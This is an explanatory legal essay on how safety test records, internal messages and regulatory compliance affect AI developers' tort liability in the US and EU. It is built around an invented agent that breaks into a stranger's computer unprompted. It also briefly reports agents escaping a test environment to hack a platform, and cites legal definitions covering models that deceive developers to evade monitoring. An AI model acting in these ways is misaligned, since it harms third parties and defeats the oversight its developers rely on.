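# Does documented compliance protect or expose AI developers when harm follows?

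## What a plaintiff must prove and which developer records matter

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person, the plaintiff, sue whoever caused the injury and recover money. In the United States it is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case. It already covers frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers test a model before release, publish part of the results, argue about the rest in internal messages and log what the model does after release. If the model then injures someone, the developer will want to use these records to show that it was careful, and the plaintiff will want to use them to show that the developer knew of the danger. Whether the records protect or expose the developer depends first on what the plaintiff has to prove.

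### Negligence

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), breaks the claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The plaintiff must show that all four are more likely than not.

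Plaintiffs seldom have difficulty establishing that a developer owed a duty of care. Courts today treat duty as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to other people, so a developer can owe it to someone who has never used its model. Most exceptions involve harm done by a third person. One Florida suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no duty to warn anyone.

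Breach is a failure to take reasonable care. A jury compares the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in the same position. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards as factors in that comparison. The standard is objective. According to Choi, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but it need not have adopted research that is not yet established in practice.

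To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct (factual or "but-for" cause) and that the connection is not too remote or unforeseeable (proximate cause). On proximate cause, Choi doubts that a developer would succeed by blaming the model as an independent actor, because the precise manner of injury does not matter if the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

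Factual cause can be hard to prove because the plaintiff must tie the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. If the developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the plaintiff must show that running it would have led the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard, and that this would have prevented the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil sees this difficulty as a reason to prefer strict liability for AI. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often loosened the requirement where it would bar a whole class of plausible claims. In failure-to-warn cases, for instance, some courts presume that the plaintiff would have heeded a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, allowing a jury to find that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident.

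Finally, the plaintiff must prove damage. Bodily injury and property damage qualify. Purely financial loss mostly does not, although Choi notes exceptions, including data-breach cases. This exclusion matters for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer by themselves. On Ramakrishnan's reading of current doctrine, a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent has no negligence claim against the developer.

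### Strict liability and the product question

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for damage the plaintiff proves it caused, however careful it was. US courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think frontier development could conceivably join the list, but they note that courts hesitate to extend it. Products liability, the body of law on defective products, is a more likely route to strict liability.

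A product can have a manufacturing, design or warning defect. A manufacturing defect means one item departs from its intended design, like a single cracked bottle in a sound batch. A design defect means the intended design is itself unreasonably dangerous, so every copy is affected. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk. Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. For design defects, many courts weigh the risks against the usefulness and look for a safer alternative at reasonable cost. Ramakrishnan regards that test, like the one for warnings, as close to negligence. What the developer knew and which alternatives it considered can therefore matter even in a nominally strict claim. Plaintiffs also do not have to choose between strict liability and negligence in advance. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads separate strict liability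 and negligence claims for both design defect and failure to warn.

All of this assumes that an AI system is a "product", which US courts have not settled. They have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms are not products. But in May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Ramakrishnan interprets that order as holding that the chatbot is a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* interprets it as leaving the question open. The case settled before the court reached the merits. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI's filings in a group of California suits describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". If the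 court accepted that description, the product claims would fail.

Even if products liability applies to AI models, it reaches only what a company sells or distributes. It would not cover a model that a thief copies from the developer's servers or one that the developer runs only in-house, but negligence covers both.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers keep a few defences, including proof that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain harms: death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that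 they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A company therefore cannot claim under the directive for an AI agent's attack on its servers, and neither can a person who has lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this last limit for companies selling AI agents.

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which some summaries still repeat, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date. The 1985 directive still covers older products unless a later substantial modification brings them under the new one (Product Law Perspective, 2026). That exception could decide which directive applies to a model that its developer keeps updating. National parliaments also have to pass implementing laws by 9 December, and not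 all will be on time. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, never became law, and each member state's own law still governs claims based on fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the directive's withdrawal and the renewed calls for a similar measure.

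### Getting the evidence

In both the United States and Europe, the injured person initially bears the burden of proof. An American plaintiff's main tool is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. These include drafts, emails and test data never meant for publication, but each side may withhold privileged communications, such as legal advice. Ramakrishnan expects that when a model has behaved egregiously, the plaintiff will usually find enough evidence of negligence through discovery to get to a jury. But discovery is expensive, which lowers what a plaintiff can expect from a settlement. Because the vast majority of viable tort claims settle, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a damaging document will more often increase a settlement than appear before a jury.

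Besides setting its own disclosure rules, the EU directive eases the claimant's burden of proof through presumptions that the defendant can rebut. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

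American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but only if the plaintiff shows something worse than carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan, the modern standard includes conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. Evidence of what the company knew can therefore multiply an award even when the claim itself requires no proof of fault.

### The records

A frontier developer's files contain at least the following.

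| Record | Public? | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a published statement of which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them | Yes | That the harm was foreseeable; breach, if the developer did not follow it |
| System card: the report that comes out with a model, describing its tests, their results and the safeguards | Yes | Care; knowledge of the risks it describes; whether users had adequate warning |
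| Raw test results | Mostly not | Care or breach; knowledge; causation; a safer alternative design |
| Staff messages | No | Knowledge; the reasons for a decision; grounds for punitive damages |
| Monitoring logs | No | Factual causation; knowledge gained after release |
| Incident reports | Some; others stay internal or go only to a regulator | Knowledge, from earlier similar events; causation |

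A plaintiff can quote a developer's public documents before discovery begins. If a safety framework names a danger, the developer will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), frameworks written for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also describe how the company divides up responsibility for risk. A plaintiff could use that description to work out whose messages to request. Developers use public documents too. Ramakrishnan notes that in one of the ChatGPT suits, OpenAI cites its published safety scorecard as evidence of thorough testing.

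Monitoring logs can help show whether the developer's model caused the damage at all. A developer can log what users do with a model that runs on its own servers. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it has no such log, and the victim of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan considers this a perverse incentive, because the riskier form of release leaves less evidence of causation.

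### One break-in, four developers

Take an invented case. A developer releases an AI agent. A user gives it an innocent errand, and in order to finish it the agent breaks into a stranger's home computer, erases the family's files and ruins the machine. Nobody told it to. (Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a near relative: a model hacks into bank accounts after a user asks it to make money.) The ruined machine is damage to private property, which both US negligence law and the EU directive cover. What the developer did before release varies:

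- Variant A: it tested the agent, found the tendency to break in and added a partial safeguard.
- Variant B: it tested, found the tendency and ignored it.
- Variant C: it never tested for it.
- Variant D: it tested, found the tendency and deleted the result.

Suppose that in the test the agent ran 1,000 simulated errands and broke into a machine in 12 of them. In variant A, the developer then adds a filter and repeats the test, and the count falls to 3.

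All four developers would owe the stranger the same compensation if the law required no proof of fault, but their exposure to negligence claims and punitive damages differs considerably.

Lawyers for both Developer A and the stranger will want the jury to read the test report. It is good evidence of reasonable care, because the company looked for the danger before release, found it and cut it by three quarters. But it also proves that the company knew its agent broke into other people's machines, knew that the filter still let through 3 break-ins per 1,000 errands, and released the agent anyway. If real use resembled the test and users ran a million errands a day, there would be 3,000 break-ins daily. The report also helps the stranger show causation, since it establishes that this agent does this kind of thing. If it mentions a stronger filter that the company turned down, the stranger has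 evidence of a safer alternative design. Ramakrishnan describes a general pattern in which a company can invoke its diligence as proof of care, but the record "creates attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys" on causation and knowledge, with punitive damages as an added risk. Developer A still has a real defence, since a jury may well think the filter was enough, and a company that tried to reduce a risk is not an obvious example of conscious disregard.

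Developer B has the report of the first test, but it is almost no help to B's defense. The plaintiff can use it to establish foreseeability and breach and to support punitive damages. Causation also looks provable. If a filter like A's was available and would have stopped 9 of every 12 break-ins, there is about a 75 percent chance that it would have stopped this one, well above the "more likely than not" standard.

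In variant C neither side has a report. The developer cannot show care, and the plaintiff has to rely on constructive knowledge, meaning what the developer should have known whether or not it did. The plaintiff must argue that a reasonable developer would have tested and that testing would have changed something. How much testing reasonable care required then matters. At a true rate of 12 in 1,000, a test of 50 errands would have turned up no break-ins about 55 percent of the time, so a plaintiff who can establish only a duty to run a small test may still fail on causation, unless the court relaxes that requirement as Ramakrishnan describes. Punitive damages are also harder to win, because no document shows that anyone at the company knew.

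Developer D knew what B knew. If the deletion was complete and no one discloses the test, D's case looks like C's, and the plaintiff may never learn that there was a test. Complete deletion is difficult in a sizable company because engineers discuss results in messages and computing records show which tests ran. If one of those traces turns up in discovery, the plaintiff can argue both that D knew and that it hid what it knew. Whether the deletion was also a wrong in itself, which lawyers call spoliation, depends on whether D already had a duty to preserve the result when it deleted it.

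## How far obeying regulation protects a defendant

No safety regulation applied to the four developers in the break-in example. If one had, a developer that could show it had fully complied would raise the compliance defence, the argument that a defendant who met the applicable rules should not be liable, or that a court should at least presume it was careful. In an ordinary American negligence case, compliance is one piece of evidence among many. At least eleven states have statutes that strengthen the defence for product manufacturers, and for a few kinds of product federal law bars the claim entirely.

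### The default rule in the United States

American courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, summaries of state tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under the third Restatement's rule of negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. The jury doesn't have to decide what a reasonable person would have done, because the legislature already has. Choi gives traffic laws as an example. In some states, a violation only creates a rebuttable presumption of negligence or counts as evidence of it.

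The proviso about the statute's aim can defeat a claim. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an 1874 English case still taught in American courses, a shipowner had ignored an order to carry sheep in pens, and the sea swept the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost the case because the order was meant to stop animals from infecting one another.

Obeying a statute helps a defendant much less than breaking one hurts it. Compliance is evidence of care, but the jury may still find that a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Similarly, under the Restatement volume on products, a product whose design or warnings breach a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, while compliance is something for the jury to consider. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, courts typically treat compliance as necessary for avoiding liability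 but not sufficient. Choi expects compliance with a good voluntary AI safety standard to be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but not automatic proof.

Suppose a regulation banned releasing any agent that broke into more than 5 machines per 1,000 test errands. Developer B released its agent at 12 per 1,000, so the stranger could use the regulation to establish breach but would still have to prove causation and damage. Developer A complied by reducing its count to 3. But if A had rejected a cheap filter that would have brought the count to zero, the stranger could still argue that a reasonable company would have used it, and a jury could agree.

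One reason for this difference is that safety rules are often minimums. Congress defined federal motor vehicle standards as minimums and provided that meeting them does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. A company that falls below a minimum has very likely been careless, but one that meets it may still have ignored a danger that the rule does not mention.

Rules also go out of date. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can review a pesticide whenever new evidence appears, but the law requires a review only every 15 years. Van der Merwe and colleagues think regulators of frontier AI could easily fall behind the technology, whereas a court acts after the harm and can ask what care was adequate in that case.

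Finally, a regulator usually depends on the company for its facts. Pesticide manufacturers submit the formula, the possible adverse effects and the test data, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI regulators to have much less information and technical competence than frontier companies. They also worry that companies will influence the regulator, and they think many courts in many states are harder to lobby than one central agency.

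### Statutory presumptions

Some state legislatures give compliance more weight than the default rule does. In Texas, a manufacturer is presumed not liable for a product's design if the design complied with mandatory federal safety standards that governed the risk in question. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. According to FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code § 82.008*, the statute does not cover manufacturing flaws.

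Because of the presumption, one plaintiff lost a judgment of nearly $26 million in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in 2024. Milburn, 23, was riding in the third-row middle seat of a Honda minivan. The seat belt came down from the ceiling and had a detachable lower anchor, which nobody had latched. She fastened the belt across her chest without noticing that it didn't cross her lap, and a collision left her quadriplegic. Her lawyers later asked 53 people to fasten an unanchored belt in the same model, and 50 did it wrong. Honda had never run such a test because, its representative explained, the belt was not a new technology.

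The jury held Honda 63 percent responsible and found the federal standard inadequate. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed by seven votes to two and gave judgment for Honda. The federal standard expressly allowed a detachable belt in that kind of seat, and the road safety agency had weighed the risk of misuse against cargo space and the cost of a fixed belt when it adopted the rule in 2004. Milburn therefore had to show that the standard itself was inadequate, not just that the belt was dangerous. The court reasoned that the presumption would serve no purpose if proof of the danger were also enough to rebut it. In dissent, Justice Devine objected that the court had turned a rebuttable presumption into a conclusive one.

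Ten years earlier, the same court had refused the presumption to another carmaker. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz*, an airbag failed to inflate, allegedly because of faulty wiring connectors. Kia's car met the federal crash-test requirements, but those measured how well an airbag protects someone once it inflates. They did not cover the risk that it would fail to inflate, so meeting them did not entitle Kia to the presumption.

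After *Milburn*, a Texas manufacturer that has the presumption does not need to show that it did its own testing. Once the presumption stood, the court had no reason to ask whether Honda should have run a usability study. This rule is easier to defend when the agency has examined the risk, as it had in *Milburn*, than when it has written a general standard and left the details to the company.

The Texas court lists ten other states with similar presumptions, and most of their statutes don't specify how to rebut them. Oklahoma's statute copies the Texas wording. Kansas lets the plaintiff win by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. This is close to the default rule, with the plaintiff's burden written into the statute.

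### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan went furthest in protecting drug companies that complied with regulation. From the mid-1990s, a company was immune from product liability there if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its drug as safe and effective, and the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the company's control. The immunity did not apply if the company had bribed an FDA official, or had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval. Michigan's highest court called the immunity an absolute defence. No other state had such a blanket rule, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff.

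According to the analysis, Michigan's immunity kept plaintiffs there out of settlements in which the maker of the antipsychotic Risperdal paid hundreds of millions of dollars over claims that it had failed to warn men that the drug could make them grow breasts. In 2011 the state's attorney general tried to recover Medicaid money spent on the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, but the immunity barred the claim even though it was for fraud. Courts later used the immunity to dismiss suits against opioid distributors. Bexis, writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, reports that a federal court in New Jersey dismissed 197 Michigan-law cases in a single 2022 ruling, and adds that the statute discouraged countless other people from suing.

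Between 1999 and 2021, legislators introduced at least 19 bills to amend or rescind the immunity (Broaddus, 2023). The repeal passed the Senate 30 to 8 and the House 79 to 30, and took effect on 13 February 2024. It does not revive claims for damage done while the immunity was in force.

Drug companies still have some protection in Michigan. The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 285* (2023) deleted the special rule for drugs but kept a rebuttable presumption in the defendant's favor for any product that complies with relevant government standards or has an agency's approval. It also kept a provision that failing to comply raises no presumption of negligence. Michigan therefore gives compliance more legal weight than noncompliance, which reverses the Restatement's preference.

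### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Because tort law is state law, preemption can end a claim before a jury hears any evidence of the defendant's care. Congress sometimes writes a preemption clause into a statute. Without one, a court may still find preemption if it is impossible to obey both laws, or if the state law would obstruct what Congress or an agency set out to do.

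In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued under New York law after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during surgery. The federal statute on medical devices prohibits states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The FDA had given this catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, and the manufacturer could not change the design or the label afterwards without permission. The Supreme Court held that the approval imposed federal requirements on that particular device and that a tort verdict would add to them, which the statute prohibits. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that reached the market through a shorter review, in which the FDA asked mainly whether the device was equivalent to an older one. The Court noted that this review took about 20 hours on average, compared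 with about 1,200 for premarket approval.

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) reached a similar result without relying on the clause. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag and argued that its absence was a design defect. Federal rules at the time required carmakers to phase in passive restraints but let them choose among several types. The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that the Department of Transportation wanted a mix of devices, partly to build public acceptance and learn which worked best, and that a state-law duty to install airbags would have frustrated that plan. A statutory provision preserving common-law liability did not save the claim, because the majority read it as still allowing federal rules to override conflicting state law.

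A drug manufacturer lost on the same type of argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her arm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA-approved label mentioned the danger, but a Vermont jury found the warning too weak. The statute had no preemption clause for prescription drugs, and FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before getting approval, so Wyeth could have complied with both federal and state law. The Court said clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning would have changed the outcome, but Wyeth had none.

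In *Durnell*, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which of these lines a pesticide label belongs to. John Durnell had used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years when he developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. On 25 June 2026 the Court ruled for Monsanto, seven to two.

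Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion starts from a clause in the pesticide statute that bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A manufacturer must use the EPA-approved label until the EPA approves or orders another, so that label is itself a federal requirement, and a state duty to add a cancer warning is in addition to it. The Court had reasoned the same way about premarket approval in *Riegel*, under an almost identical clause. The majority distinguished *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which farmers complained that a pesticide had stunted their crops, because the EPA had not reviewed whether that product worked, whereas it does review whether pesticides are safe.

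Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the approval was only the agency's best judgment. The statute makes registration *prima facie* (rebuttable) evidence of compliance and separately prohibits selling a pesticide without adequate warnings. On this view, Missouri was enforcing the same duty that federal law imposed. Jackson pointed to an earlier Roundup product whose label the EPA approved in 1999. The agency soon found that the product could leak onto the user and penalised Monsanto for the missing warning. Jackson also counted at least six times the EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval, which weakens the argument that Monsanto had no choice.

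Monsanto had already settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and roughly 65,000 state suits were pending, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). The article treats the decision as narrow, since it interprets one provision of one statute and sets no general rule against state liability for products that a federal agency has called safe. The majority left room for other theories of liability, and Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, lists design defect, negligent testing and fraud among the claims that plaintiffs may still bring.

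Negligent-testing claims survive, which matters for AI because a rule that protected only a developer's warnings would still let plaintiffs challenge its testing. Preemption of the *Durnell* kind also depends on a binding federal requirement. A voluntary programme in which a government agency examined models before release would probably not create one, however thoroughly the agency examined them.

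### When the company withheld what it knew

All of these protections assume that the regulator made an informed decision. Under the comments to the products Restatement, compliance deserves little or no weight if the company gave the agency false information or withheld necessary information. The Texas and Michigan statutes had similar exceptions, which also covered information withheld after the product reached the market, so a company could lose its protection by concealing what it learned from complaints and monitoring.

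An exception for concealment can be much weaker in court than it looks in the statute. Supporters of Michigan's repeal argued that intentional misrepresentation is hard to prove in a civil case, and that federal agencies hesitate to pursue it because a conviction would shut the company out of Medicare and Medicaid. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts state claims based solely on fraud against the FDA, since policing such fraud is the agency's job. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether *Buckman* also blocked exceptions like Michigan's, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split four to four, leaving the question open.

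For prescription drugs, the Court has placed more of the burden on the manufacturer. Under *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), a company claiming preemption must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning state law required, and that the FDA told the company it would not approve that warning. A company with an incomplete file cannot meet that test. The majority in *Durnell* relied less on the quality of the original file than on the manufacturer's continuing duty to report new information about adverse effects, which civil and criminal penalties enforce.

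These rules are hardest on Developer D in the break-in example. If D had obtained an approval after deleting the result that showed 12 break-ins, and a trace of the test later emerged, D could lose the benefit of the approval. Developer C is in a better position because it never tested for break-ins and so had no result to withhold. An exception for concealment applies to C only if the regulation required the test, as pesticide law requires data on cancer risk. Without mandatory testing, a compliance defence would protect a company that avoided finding out about its product's risks.

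### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also gives much more weight to a breach than to compliance. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law, as long as the requirement was meant to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. That condition is close to the *Gorris* limit on negligence per se. If the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions.

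The directive does not presume that a compliant product is safe. A court considers safety requirements, among other circumstances, when it decides what safety people were entitled to expect, and a product can meet every requirement and still be less safe than that. The courts will have to decide whether the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as mandatory product safety requirements.

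Under the directive's one real compliance defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that its product is defective because it complies with legal requirements. The law must have required the dangerous feature. If a statute obliged every AI agent to keep a remote-access channel open for inspectors, and a thief used that channel to reach a user's files, the developer could invoke the defence. It could not invoke it merely because its agent had passed a required test, since passing a test does not prevent a company from making its product safer. The reasoning in *Durnell*, that Monsanto had to use the approved label, is closer to this defence than to the general claim that a compliant company has done enough.

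### Should compliance protect more?

Economists and lawyers who favour a broader defence argue first that an expert agency looks at everyone whom a product helps or harms, while a jury sees one badly injured person. W. Kip Viscusi and colleagues argued in the 1990s that FDA regulation of drugs was already so stringent that adding liability would deter useful products. Michigan's legislators heard arguments in 1995 that liability reduced investment in research, held back new and safer drugs and raised insurance premiums. The *Durnell* majority adopted an argument from fairness when it objected to penalising a manufacturer for doing what the government required. A company that sells nationwide also benefits from one set of requirements instead of fifty.

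The economist Steven Shavell gave the best-known answer in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A regulator cannot tailor its rules to every company, so it sets requirements that suit the average one. If compliance ended liability, a company whose product was more dangerous than average would have no reason to do more. By the same reasoning, Shavell doubted that every violation should count as negligence, since some requirements are wasteful for the company that breaks them. The default American rule follows him in not letting compliance end liability, but it generally treats violating a safety statute as negligence.

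Opponents of a broader defence also value lawsuits as a source of information. Supporters of Michigan's repeal told legislators that FDA officials had long regarded approval and litigation as separate layers of protection, because lawsuits reveal side effects that clinical trials missed. Jackson made the same point about pesticides. Defenders of preemption reply that agencies have other ways to get this information. The EPA can demand new data, and anyone can petition it to cancel a registration and then challenge its decision in court. Those routes may correct the label for future buyers, but they don't compensate people who are already ill.

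Michigan's long experience with immunity does not settle the dispute. The Senate analysis does not measure whether immunity brought the state new drugs or made drugs less safe. These effects would be difficult to measure because a drug company sells the same pills in every state, so immunity in one of them barely changes how carefully it tests. Opponents of full repeal in Michigan suggested a rebuttable presumption as a compromise, but *Milburn* shows that such a presumption can be nearly as strong as an immunity if courts make it hard to rebut.

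Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has proposed that judges check the agency's record to see whether it considered the risk at issue, and defer to the agency only to that extent. This seems the most persuasive position for AI, because the usual argument for deference is the regulator's expertise, and much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature is entitled to shield compliant developers, but urge caution.

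### What the regulator must have reviewed

Under the products Restatement, compliance can occasionally be conclusive. Its comments describe a recent rule that addresses the specific design or warning in dispute, and an agency that deliberated fully, fairly and thoroughly. Courts mostly consider similar factors, even when they are interpreting very different statutes. Honda won because the road safety agency had considered misuse of the type of seat belt at issue, while Kia lost because the standard did not deal with airbags that fail to inflate. Under *Riegel* and *Lohr*, a review of a medical device's safety protects the manufacturer, but a finding that the device resembles an older product does not.

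What Developer A gains from sending its test report to a regulator therefore depends on what the regulator does with it. If the regulator only receives the report, which may be all that a disclosure law requires, A has little more than evidence of openness, because no official has decided that 3 break-ins per 1,000 errands is acceptable. If the regulator checked the test method, considered the stronger filter and approved the agent at that rate, it would have made the kind of decision that persuaded the Texas court. Even then, the approval would cover only break-ins, not other harms such as fraud, and only the version that the regulator saw. A pesticide manufacturer generally has to apply to amend its registration when it changes the label, and an AI developer that kept updating its agent would need a similar process before it could rely on the original approval.

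## What frontier AI laws make developers write down

The three main laws on frontier AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. They require developers to write down how they handle severe risks, publish part of what they write and report some incidents. None of them offers developers official approval of a model or requires it before release.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
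|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties generally start above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
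| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

### California

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or escapes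 the control of its developer or user.

A developer above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from models it runs only in-house. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years, so the original should still exist if a plaintiff sues within that time. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from in-house use.

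Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, although the civil penalty applies only to large ones. An incident qualifies if tampering with a model's weights or losing control of the model causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. It also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent in the break-in example destroyed a computer but injured nobody, so its developer would probably not have to report it to the state. In a real attack in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

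SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, not when it should have known about it. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore never have to report.

SB 53 also creates a record of what senior people knew. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and share the concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. California generally allows punitive damages against a corporation only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, for example by consciously disregarding a known danger. A quarterly report on an employee's warning could help prove such fault.

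### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, amendments that brought it close to SB 53, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident the same way, but the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from SB 53 in several ways that matter for developers' records.

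New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's 72-hour reporting period also starts earlier, when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. An engineer's message reporting the relevant facts could start that period before management reaches any conclusion, and it would later be evidence of when the company knew them.

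New York also has a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements. Large developers must register with the office by 1 January 2027. It has opened registration, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

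### The European Union

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators to inspect on request. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

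The details are in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice that independent experts gave the Commission in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model. In the report, it must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Developer A would have to justify releasing an agent that still broke into 3 machines per 1,000 errands, and the conditions it listed would be evidence of what it had foreseen.

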